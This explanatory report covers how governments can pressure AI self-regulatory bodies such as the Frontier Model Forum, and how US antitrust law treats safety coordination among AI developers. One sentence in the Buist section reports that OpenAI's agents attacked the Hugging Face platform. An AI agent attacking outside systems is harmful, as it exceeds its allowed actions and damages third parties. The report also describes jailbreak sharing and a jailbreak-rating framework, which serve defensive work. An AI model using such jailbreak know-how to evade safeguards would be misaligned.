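# How governments use legal status to pressure industry self-regulatory bodies for AI safety

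## What is an industry self-regulatory body, and how can its legal status be used to control it?

An industry self-regulatory body is an organization through which competing firms set, check or enforce rules for themselves. Stockbrokers, advertisers, newspapers and the professions have run such bodies for generations. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have had a modest one, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. Six companies use it to write shared safety guidance and warn each other about weaknesses in their models.

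A government that dislikes the work of an industry self-regulatory body can ban the body or change the law that applies to it. A body's legal status consists of its corporate form, powers, exemptions and liabilities. A government can change the body's conduct without giving it orders by altering that status, requiring official approval of the body or its rules, or changing whom it represents. Governments also have good reasons to take each of these steps, since competitors meeting to agree on rules is a long-standing concern in competition law.

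### From private club to delegated power

An industry regulates itself when it writes and applies rules for its own members without being legally required to. An encyclopedia entry on FindLaw, drawing on the legal scholar Julia Black, describes self-regulation as a collective constraint that does not come directly from government and that produces results firms would not reach by acting individually in a market. A single company's safety policy does not meet this definition until other firms sign up to it.

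An arrangement is co-regulation when the state sets, approves or enforces the framework within which a private body writes or applies rules. For the professions, *Regulatory Structures* (2021), from Australia's Professional Standards Councils, applies the term once legislation gives the professional association a formal role. Professional associations were at first the main regulators of their members, and governments became involved later.

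A standards body has the narrower task of writing technical specifications or test methods. These may have no legal effect when published, but they can have a great deal once a statute or procurement contract refers to them. A standards body can therefore matter a lot to a government even if it regulates nobody.

The FindLaw entry sets out two separate scales for classifying a self-regulatory body. The first is who has the final say over the rules. At one end, the firms decide privately; further along, representatives of the public interest take part without deciding; at the far end, a minister or an independent public authority approves the rules. The second is the rules' legal force, which ranges from purely voluntary standards, through norms whose breach brings ostracism, to codes that apply unless a firm can show it met the goal some other way, and finally to binding rules with legal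 sanctions. A body can move along one scale without moving along the other. For example, a government could demand approval over rules that remain voluntary, which would give officials a say in the body's work without giving the body any new authority in return.

Black (1996), in *Constitutionalising Self-Regulation*, sorted the field into four types by the part the state plays:

- *Voluntary* self-regulation involves no state action, direct or indirect.
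- *Coerced* self-regulation is the industry's own work, but the industry does it because the government has threatened to legislate.
- *Sanctioned* self-regulation consists of rules that the industry writes and the government approves.
- *Mandated* self-regulation exists where the government requires or designates a group to write and enforce rules within a framework that the government has laid down.

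Real bodies often fit more than one of these types. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, is both mandated and sanctioned. Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code went through an official assessment.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on July 26, 2023, according to The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Five days earlier, these four companies and three others had made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to establish or join a forum for shared safety standards. The Forum is therefore voluntary in Black's sense, with the qualification that, although no law required it, the White House had just secured a promise to create something like it.

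In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum announced that Amazon and Meta were joining, bringing its membership to six. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, listed the same six members in testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in June 2026 (Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*). According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company must have the resources to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, published guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, and internal safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months, so the threshold for membership rises as models improve.

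The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, according to its *Our mission* page. That section covers business leagues, which are associations of firms with a common business interest that work to improve conditions across a line of business and pay no profits to their members. Chambers of commerce have the same legal form. Such an association may lobby, though the Forum has a policy against it. The status exempts an association from income tax but does very little else. It gives the association no authority over members or outsiders and no protection from antitrust law.

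The Frontier Model Forum is small. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund financed by the founding companies and several philanthropies. The fund has made two rounds of grants totaling a little over $9 million.

The Frontier Model Forum's most distinctive product is an agreement among its members to share information. All of them had signed by March 2025, after their experts and lawyers had spent about a year working out its scope, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Members may share three kinds of information: vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards); threats, such as the identity of people trying to break into or manipulate a model;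 and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Recipients may use the information only for certain purposes. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, including safety evaluations, safeguards and incident response.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) reports that members use the channel to exchange material including jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, but it gives no figures on volume and no example of a release that changed as a result. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced that they would also use the Forum to share information about Chinese-linked attempts to steal their proprietary information, according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026).

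In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a method for rating how dangerous a jailbreak is in the cyber domain. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes four scores: how much capability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easy the technique is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compared the framework to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. The Forum is taking public comments until December 21, 2026.

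The Forum's measures are voluntary. Its three mandates are to identify best practices, advance safety science and facilitate information sharing. It has no mandate to inspect a laboratory, fine a member or hold back a model. The sharing agreement permits disclosure but does not require it, and a company can ignore the jailbreak ratings without breaking any rule. The Forum's closest thing to a power is that it can reject applicants that have no safety process, but each company still decides whether to delay its own models. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to launch a separate Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

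### Five questions about independence

Independence is a body's ability to reach and publish decisions that neither the government nor its members can dictate. It is hard to observe directly because a body that someone else controls will rarely admit it. Five related facts are easier to check, and an outsider can usually find them in a statute, bylaws or an annual report.

| Question | Sign of control by the state | Sign of control by members | Frontier Model Forum |
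|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the leaders? | Officials fill seats or can veto names | Member firms fill every seat | Six directors, one from each member firm |
| Who pays? | The state can withhold a grant or levy | Members can stop paying fees | Member fees |
| Who approves the rules? | An agency must accept them first | Members must agree to them first | No agency; the Forum revises its jailbreak ratings "in consultation with" members |
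| Who may overrule a decision? | A minister or agency can reverse it | The members' board can reverse it | No outside authority; each member decides what to follow |
| Who can dissolve the body? | Officials can revoke its charter or recognition | Members can vote to close it, or leave | In practice the members, by leaving |

Judging by these answers, the Forum is almost wholly independent of the state but depends heavily on its members. Its directors are employees of the member companies, most of them from policy or public-affairs departments. If the six companies paid equal fees (the Forum does not publish the split), each would contribute about $500,000 a year, which is a sixth of the Forum's operating revenue but a small sum for any of them. The founders had intended some outside influence, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* page from the founding period set out a plan for an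 advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives". The Forum's current description of its governance lists an executive director and an operating board, but no advisory board.

Where members already control a self-regulatory body, a public appointee on its board or a duty to publish decisions may weaken their control and make the body more independent. State involvement can also make a body answer to the government as well as its members. One proposed US law would put independent verification organizations, private assessors that judge whether an AI developer's safeguards are adequate, in a similar position. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a discussion draft of June 2026 that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing advanced AI, license these assessors and would require each frontier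 developer to retain one for regular audits. The assessors would then depend on the government for their licences and on developers for their business.

### Three levers

The Forum has no statutory powers for a government to take away. Losing its tax exemption would do little harm, because income tax applies to surplus and a body that spends its fees has hardly any. A change in legal status would do more harm by exposing the Forum's members to liability. Suppose an antitrust agency announced that it was examining exchanges of information between AI developers. Each company's lawyers, who represent the company and not the Forum, would tell staff to share less. Because sharing is reciprocal, each firm that held back would give the others less reason to contribute. The Forum would keep its board, agreement and website, but its members would gradually stop sharing information through it.

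The Frontier Model Forum describes a mechanism like this. In a May 2026 brief, it wrote that the value of sharing "erodes quickly" when participants fear penalties or liability, that legal ambiguity makes this worse, and that companies will limit what they share if taking part exposes them to mandatory reporting. Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allow firms to exchange, and on when information they volunteer to an agency might become public. These statements come from an interested party that would benefit from legal protection, and they include no measure of how much sharing legal risk has prevented. The agreement is somewhat better evidence. Members spent about a year working on its scope and legal protections before signing, and they limited it to three categories of information and a closed list of uses. But legal concerns may not fully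 explain the narrow scope, which the Forum says it also chose to keep the exchange useful to engineers.

An exemption can serve as a lever too. A government that shields a body from liability on conditions has acquired something to withdraw.

Under an **approval requirement**, the law recognizes a body or its rules only after an agency accepts them. The body's staff therefore ask officials informally what would pass, drop provisions that seem likely to cause trouble, and submit a draft the agency can accept. The agency can shape the rules this way while refusing few drafts, so the number of refusals understates its influence. How much this influence matters depends on what an approved body can do. Under the June 2026 draft as first released, a developer could ignore its assessor's recommendations, so control over licences would have given CAISI influence only over advice. Transformer reported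 that, according to a congressional aide, the version to be introduced would require developers to do what the assessor deemed necessary. CAISI's licensing power would then give it influence over how companies build and release models.

The Forum can now revise its jailbreak ratings whenever a new technique appears. If each revision had to wait a year for an agency's approval, even an approved revision would arrive after the models used for comparison in the Forum's definition of a frontier model had changed.

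**Representative role.** A body can speak for an industry only if others accept it as the industry's representative. A government can shift that role elsewhere by consulting a rival, giving a seat on an official committee to someone else, or dealing with companies one at a time. Firms then send their senior people to wherever decisions are being made. The old body's rules stay the same, but it has less to offer members in return for their fees, and its guidance carries less weight with outsiders. The Forum has some standing as a representative. It joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium as a founding member in February 2024, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists comments it has since filed with federal agencies. But Meserole told the subcommittee that many frontier developers already have their own voluntary channels to CAISI. An administration that wanted to sideline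 the Forum could favour those channels.

### Why a government might prefer a lever to a ban

The most obvious reason for a government to pressure a lawful association rather than ban it is that a ban would normally need new legislation or a successful lawsuit. An agency can often use its existing powers to open an inquiry, hold back an approval or change whom it consults.

A ban would also disperse the companies' engineers, whom the government needs because they know which safeguards fail and how. Much of that knowledge exists nowhere else, and officials can keep using it if they steer a body instead of banning it.

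The courts also give governments a reason to prefer these levers to an outright ban. Outlawing an association whose main output is published guidance would invite an immediate challenge under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech and association. The levers are harder to challenge because US courts generally review final agency actions, and early steps often do not qualify. In *FTC v. Standard Oil Company of California* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a company could not sue over the Federal Trade Commission's decision to issue a complaint against it, because issuing the complaint was not a final action. A formal refusal of a licence is much easier to contest than a long silence or an invitation that never comes. These incentives do not establish that any particular official had them in mind.

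### The case for using the levers

The same powers have legitimate uses, and the Forum shows why a government might want them. Its members compete for the same customers. If they agreed to hold back a model until it passed a shared test, the agreement could be prudent and still leave customers with fewer products and perhaps higher prices. A safety agreement can also include hints about release dates or prices, and the members are badly placed to police themselves. The Forum addresses that danger by limiting what members may share and what they may do with the information. Outside scrutiny gives them a reason to keep to those limits.

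Firms outside the Forum have a separate complaint about being excluded. A start-up cannot join if it cannot afford frontier-scale development or three years of contributions. When the sharing agreement began, the Forum shared the information only with its members, so a smaller developer might learn of a jailbreak later than its largest competitors. In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. The harm to outsiders would grow if a government buyer or an insurer began to treat the Forum's methods as the standard for a safe product, because incumbents would then be setting the conditions for entering their own market. Official approval of the rules, with a hearing for outsiders, is a reasonable remedy.

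Public accountability is the broadest ground. Decisions about biological or cyber risks affect people who buy nothing from these companies and have no vote on the Forum's board. Requiring the Forum to publish and explain its rules, or to seat members of the public, gives those people some influence over a body that otherwise answers to six firms. Such requirements seem compatible with self-regulation, since the professions have accepted similar public involvement for decades, despite many complaints.

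### Telling oversight from pressure

A government can use the same lever for either purpose, so its choice of lever is weak evidence of which purpose it has. Better evidence is whether the procedure includes published criteria, stated reasons, deadlines and a right of appeal.

Suppose an agency refuses licences to two private assessors. The first applied under published criteria for technical competence and conflicts of interest. The agency replied within its own 90-day deadline, explained that half of the assessor's income came from a single developer, and said where to appeal. The second heard nothing for a year, then learned by phone that the agency was "not comfortable", and received no decision to challenge in court. Both refusals may have been right. But only the first assessor knows what to fix, and only in that case could a journalist or judge discover whether the real objection was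 a critical report on a company the government favoured.

Each feature prevents a particular kind of abuse. Published criteria stop officials from inventing a requirement after they have seen who applied. If officials must give reasons, others can compare the decision with the criteria and with the treatment of other applicants. A deadline stops officials from blocking a proposal by never acting on it. An appeal lets someone with less stake in the decision review it.

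The test measures only procedure, so a government could pass it with criteria so strict that no independent body would qualify. That would be heavy control, but opponents could see it and contest it. Vague criteria such as "the public interest" would also formally pass, although they defeat the test's purpose. The test fits the representative role poorly, because governments everywhere choose informally whom to consult and nobody has a right to appeal against not being invited. For that role, a looser test has to suffice, based on whether officials have explained how they chose and whether the body lost its place soon after publishing something unwelcome.

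Private gatekeepers can also fail the test. The Forum publishes its membership criteria, but its Membership page gives applicants only an email address, with no deadline for an answer, no promise to explain the decision and no appeal.

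## How does antitrust law decide whether AI companies may coordinate on safety?

Under US antitrust law, courts judge a safety agreement between competing AI companies as they would any other agreement, by its effect on competition, and they give little weight to the companies' good intentions. Sharing a test for dangerous capabilities is usually lawful, but a joint promise to develop models more slowly probably is not. A common rule about when to release a model falls between the two. Companies can get extra legal protection in several ways, but officials can refuse or withdraw most of it.

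### The Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids any contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains someone's trade, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. The section applies only to agreements, so a company that decides on its own to delay a model does not violate it, even if a rival later makes the same choice.

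Some agreements are illegal per se, which means that once a plaintiff proves the agreement exists, the court will not hear evidence that it was harmless or well meant. Price fixing is the standard example, and another is a "naked" restriction of output, meaning one that serves no wider joint project. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual.

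The rule of reason covers everything else. In *Ohio v. American Express* (2018), the Supreme Court set out three steps. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition, such as higher prices, lower output or worse products. The defendants can then respond by showing that their conduct benefits competition. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with less harm to competition.

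Much therefore depends on what a court accepts as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering society had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, holding that nobody can justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Court also ruled against lawyers who had refused to represent poor defendants until Washington, D.C. raised their fees, although higher fees might well have improved the defence those clients received.

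### Tests, release thresholds and slowdowns

If six developers adopt the same test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and each decides alone what to do about its score, a court would apply the rule of reason because they haven't agreed to sell or build less. The developers would probably win, since a common test avoids duplicated work and lets customers compare products.

AI companies could still face antitrust problems over the information they share. According to an analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' commentary, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department addressed a similar issue in a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. The agencies thought properly designed exchanges of technical material, such as threat signatures and defensive measures, were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and they distinguished this material from information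 about prices, output, costs and strategic plans. By the same reasoning, a developer can fairly safely send its rivals a jailbreak, but telling them that its next model scores 80% on the shared test and ships in March is much riskier.

Companies can also rig a test. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. They won 394 to 390, and the Supreme Court upheld a judgment against the largest of them. A group of AI developers that designed a test around the weaknesses of a rival's models would face a similar claim.

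A common release threshold goes further, because it would keep some products off the market for a time. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something like one in an essay of September 12, 2026. As the law firm Holland & Knight describes it, a model that showed a given capability would need certain safety certifications before its developer could release it or develop it further. But trade bodies have long set safety standards, and a court would probably apply the rule of reason if the threshold were objective, tied to a real hazard and open to developers outside the group.

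*Professional Engineers* makes it hard to rely on benefits to society, so the companies would need to present the benefit as a better product, for instance by showing that customers buy more AI when they trust it. They would also need to explain why a milder measure, such as publishing each model's score, would not have been enough.

The threshold would carry more legal risk if other firms enforced it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that a gas association had denied its heater a seal of approval without objective tests, and that gas utilities then refused to supply gas to anyone who installed it. The Supreme Court let the case proceed. Cloud companies that refused to host any model without the group's certificate would be in much the same position as those utilities.

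An agreement to slow development is the hardest to defend. Amodei suggested that developers might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training they run and the use of AI to improve AI. Holland & Knight think a court could classify this as a restriction on output, and that the outcome would then depend on which of the two legal tests the court applied. They advise companies to fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable.

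A court might hesitate to call an agreement to slow AI development illegal per se, because judges usually reserve that treatment for restraints they know well and have little experience with agreements about the pace of innovation. The nearest precedent is a 1969 lawsuit in which the Justice Department accused the big US carmakers and their trade association of conspiring to delay pollution controls. The defendants settled, so no court ruled on the theory at trial.

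But even the rule of reason might not protect the companies. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied it to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league needs some common rules, but still struck the limit down. An AI slowdown is meant to reduce a certain kind of competition. Under *Professional Engineers*, stating that purpose comes close to admitting a violation, so Holland & Knight probably overstate how much the choice of test matters. The companies' best argument would be that rushed models are worse products for buyers, which is plausible but would need evidence.

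### State-action immunity

A state government can authorize conduct that would otherwise break federal antitrust law. The Supreme Court established this doctrine in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), when it upheld a California programme that kept raisins off the market to support their price. The programme plainly restricted output, but it was lawful because the state had adopted it.

Private parties can share a state's immunity from antitrust law under two conditions from *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980). The state must have clearly stated a policy of displacing competition, and it must actively supervise the private conduct. California failed the second condition because it enforced the prices wine producers set but did not review whether those prices were reasonable.

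The supervision requirement also applies to official bodies whose members work in the trade. Practising dentists held most of the seats on North Carolina's dental board, which sent at least 47 letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court denied the board immunity because the state had not supervised the decision to send them. A supervisor must have the power to veto or change a decision, must not be active in the market, and must actually review the decision's substance rather than merely have the authority to do so.

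A state could use the state-action doctrine to protect an AI body from antitrust liability. It could pass a law letting developers set a common release threshold and appoint officials to review each version. The state could later end the protection by repealing the law, vetoing the threshold, or failing to review it. In *FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992), the Supreme Court refused immunity to insurers whose joint rates took effect unless state officials objected, because the officials had barely looked at the rates. AI companies would likewise depend on the diligence of officials they did not control, and might learn of a lapse only when someone sued.

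Encouragement from federal officials gives no comparable protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that the government had known about their price-supporting scheme, but the Court held that tacit approval by officials conferred no immunity. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could not defend against an antitrust claim simply by showing that the president had invited it to join. Courts have occasionally set antitrust law aside where a federal regulator closely supervises the same conduct, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for share offerings, but frontier AI has no such regulator.

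### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to cover joint research, then extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the activities it covers, and a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of the triple damages antitrust law normally awards. To qualify for the limit on damages, participants must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of starting.

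The 2004 amendment protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them. Its definition of a "standards development organization" excludes the participants, and companies that join in the work and stand to gain directly from it remain fully liable. To qualify, a body must also have openness, balance among interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The Frontier Model Forum would have trouble qualifying, since it admits only frontier developers and publishes no appeals process for applicants it rejects.

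Treble damages can leave a defendant owing more than three times what it would owe under single damages. Suppose four developers agree to slow down, and a jury finds that the agreement made their subscriptions worth $1 a month less to 5 million customers for a year. The actual loss is $60 million. Three of the developers settle for $10 million each. Each antitrust defendant is liable for the whole amount and cannot make the others contribute, and courts subtract settlements after trebling. The fourth developer would therefore owe $150 million, compared with $30 million under single damages.

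| | Treble damages | Single damages |
|---|---|---|
| Loss found by the jury | $60 million | $60 million |
| Total award | $180 million | $60 million |
| Less settlements by three developers | $30 million | $30 million |
| Owed by the fourth developer | $150 million | $30 million |

The last developer owes five times as much under treble damages as under single damages. If it thought it had a 10% chance of losing, its expected bill would be $15 million instead of $3 million, before lawyers' fees, so it would have good reason to settle even a weak claim. Under the Act, a standards body that had notified the agencies would face only the smaller award, though even that would ruin a body as small as the Forum. The body's members, whose money is really at stake, would still be exposed to the larger award.

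Developers can get broader protection by notifying the agencies of a joint research venture, because the Act then covers the companies themselves. Joint testing and the exchange of research results qualify as joint research under the Act. An agreement to slow down does not qualify, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict participants' separate research, unless they need the restriction to prevent misuse of the venture's secrets.

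The Act is also the hardest of these protections for an administration to use to apply pressure. The agencies do not approve notifications, so they cannot refuse one, and only Congress can take the protection away. The agencies can still sue over conduct they think is unlawful or outside the notified activity.

### Business review letters

A company or association can describe a plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division and ask whether the Division would challenge it. If the Division has no objection, it replies that it has no present intention to challenge the plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. The Division has used this procedure for safety work before. In 2000, for example, it approved a plan by the Electric Power Research Institute for energy companies to exchange information about cyber threats.

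These letters are the easiest protection to refuse or withdraw. The Division can decline to answer, and a favourable letter describes the Division's intentions only as of the day it is signed. A letter does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, although, according to commentary on Mondaq, a court may find agency guidance persuasive.

The US Justice Department's Antitrust Division can put pressure on a standards body without filing a case or issuing an order, as it did with IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards. In 2015 the Division told IEEE in a letter that it would not challenge a new policy on licensing patents. In 2020, under different leadership, the Division sent a second letter that called the first outdated and urged IEEE to reconsider the policy. IEEE changed the policy from 2023. Patent owners had been objecting to it for years, so the second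 letter was probably only one of the causes.

### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives the broadest protection. Companies in an approved "voluntary agreement" get a defence against civil and criminal antitrust claims for what they do under it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used the section in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

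To start the process, an official acting for the president must find that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defence or to preparedness for it. National defence here includes protecting critical infrastructure. Officials then convene the companies and supervise their meetings. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must consult the FTC's chair and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it, and they can end it sooner.

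Most of the Act's main powers lapse unless Congress extends them. Section 708 is one of four sections exempt from the Act's expiry date, so it stays in force unless Congress repeals it.

Section 708 could in principle cover a common release threshold, and perhaps a slowdown. But companies would have to accept government control over the agreement's agenda, membership and duration. An administration could end the agreement after companies had reorganized their work around it. A body that wants to stay independent therefore has reason to prefer the 1984 Act, which offers weaker protection that the executive branch cannot revoke.

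### The dispute over an exemption

For 24 years, companies could also consult official guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew them in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article, quotes him saying the withdrawal "left millions of businesses in the dark".

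The loss of the old guidelines probably mattered less for frontier AI than for smaller industries. Under those guidelines, the two agencies generally promised not to challenge a collaboration whose members had no more than 20% of the market, though agreements that were illegal per se were excluded. A group that included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would have had trouble staying within that limit. In February 2026 the agencies opened an inquiry into replacement guidelines, and the comment period closed in May. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, proposed a threshold of 25% for research collaborations, which the same group of companies might also exceed.

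The argument became public with Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as writing that the government should mediate talks between companies "or at least enable" them, and should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." No agency can fully grant such a waiver on its own authority. The Justice Department and the FTC can promise not to sue, but that would not stop a customer or a state attorney general from suing. Full protection would need an agreement under section 708 or a new statute. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations.

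Current and former antitrust officials were sceptical, in statements collected by Mondaq. Ferguson said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", where a moat is anything that keeps competitors out of a company's market. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it withdrew the guidelines, wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books." Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the Antitrust Division, said that AI companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needed no exemption because the law did not forbid it.

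In October 2025, well before the request for a waiver, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

Stanley Woodward, who runs the Antitrust Division, was the most accommodating. He thought existing law was sufficient, but said anyone from a frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", and he cited the 2014 cybersecurity statement as a model. Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department was considering guidance on AI safety, but neither agency appears to have issued any by December.

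The officials disagreed less than their tone suggests. All of them accepted that companies may share information about threats, and none endorsed an exemption for slowing development. They did not say how they would treat a common release threshold, the kind of agreement on which companies most need an answer. Woodward's offer of a meeting does not resolve this, because a meeting comes with no published criteria, deadline or decision to appeal.

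### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On September 18, 2026, six days after the essay appeared, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent all other paying subscribers in the country. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs allege the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that they seek treble damages and an injunction. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

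The plaintiffs argue that slower model improvement harms subscribers by giving them less for their money. They say rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which restates the rule from *Professional Engineers*. They accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, which courts generally protect anyway.

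The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. In one reply, quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption". A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs also cite a statement signed in July by senior employees of several developers that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

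These statements show that the companies talked and that their leaders liked the idea of a slower pace, but they are weaker evidence that anyone made a commitment. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by rivals is not enough. Altman's full sentence was about beginning work to give the public confidence in AI safety, and he did not promise to hold back a model. OpenAI also had its own reason to slow down, because it had paused some of its training after its agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July.

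Damages may be even harder to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show how good each model would have become without the agreement. They also filed suit less than a week after the events they describe as central to the agreement. Internal messages could make their case much stronger if the judge allows them to demand documents.

The rulings so far concern procedure, and none has settled whether the alleged conduct would be illegal. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On November 16, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that the judge had refused to let it separate.

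### Does legal uncertainty deter useful cooperation?

AI Central quotes Anthropic as saying that clarity on antitrust "would help determine whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". The Frontier Model Forum's members spent a year on their information-sharing agreement, presumably in part because of antitrust worries.

Legal uncertainty did not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from holding talks in 2026 without a waiver, though it may have limited what they discussed, which outsiders cannot see. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies can already do more collective safety work than the debate suggests. His argument is convincing for test methods and threat reports, but less so for release thresholds, where the law is unclear.

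*Buist* may add to the deterrent. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If a court accepts that reasoning, lawyers will advise companies to stop asking in public what the law allows. The remaining talks would be confidential and harder for outsiders to monitor.

### Would an exemption protect incumbents?

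For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether AI safety cooperation needed special protection. One replied that industries had often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that agencies lacked both the authority and the expertise to trade off competition against safety, and that accepting safety as an excuse would invite many other excuses. Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

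However, an exemption for a slowdown would not automatically protect incumbents. If four leading developers slowed down and everyone else carried on, the others would start to catch up. Incumbents gain more when the rules also bind outsiders, for instance when a regulator adopts the leaders' threshold as a condition for selling a model. The leaders could then set a standard that they already met but a start-up could not afford to meet. Ferguson's remark was about this combination of regulation and exemption, and his objection is much weaker against an exemption for sharing information about jailbreaks.

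Congress could also attach conditions to an antitrust exemption. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that developers who claim antitrust protection should have to release capable models on a predictable schedule with open weights, which anyone can download and run. Outsiders would then benefit from the leading developers' cooperation too. The proposal requires independent risk evaluations before each release, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Whoever judged whether companies met these conditions would have leverage over every company that relied on the exemption.

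Congress passed a narrower exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. Congress let the law expire on October 1, 2025, then revived it that November for less than three months. A body that relied on a similar temporary law would have to keep persuading Congress to renew it.

Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. Guidance is probably the best course for test methods and threat reports, where the law is already favourable and companies mainly need reassurance. One expert preferred it because agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a statute. But an administration could also withdraw it because it disliked what an AI safety body had published. Even while in effect, guidance would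 not prevent another lawsuit like *Buist*.

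## What happened to industry bodies that governments challenged under antitrust law?

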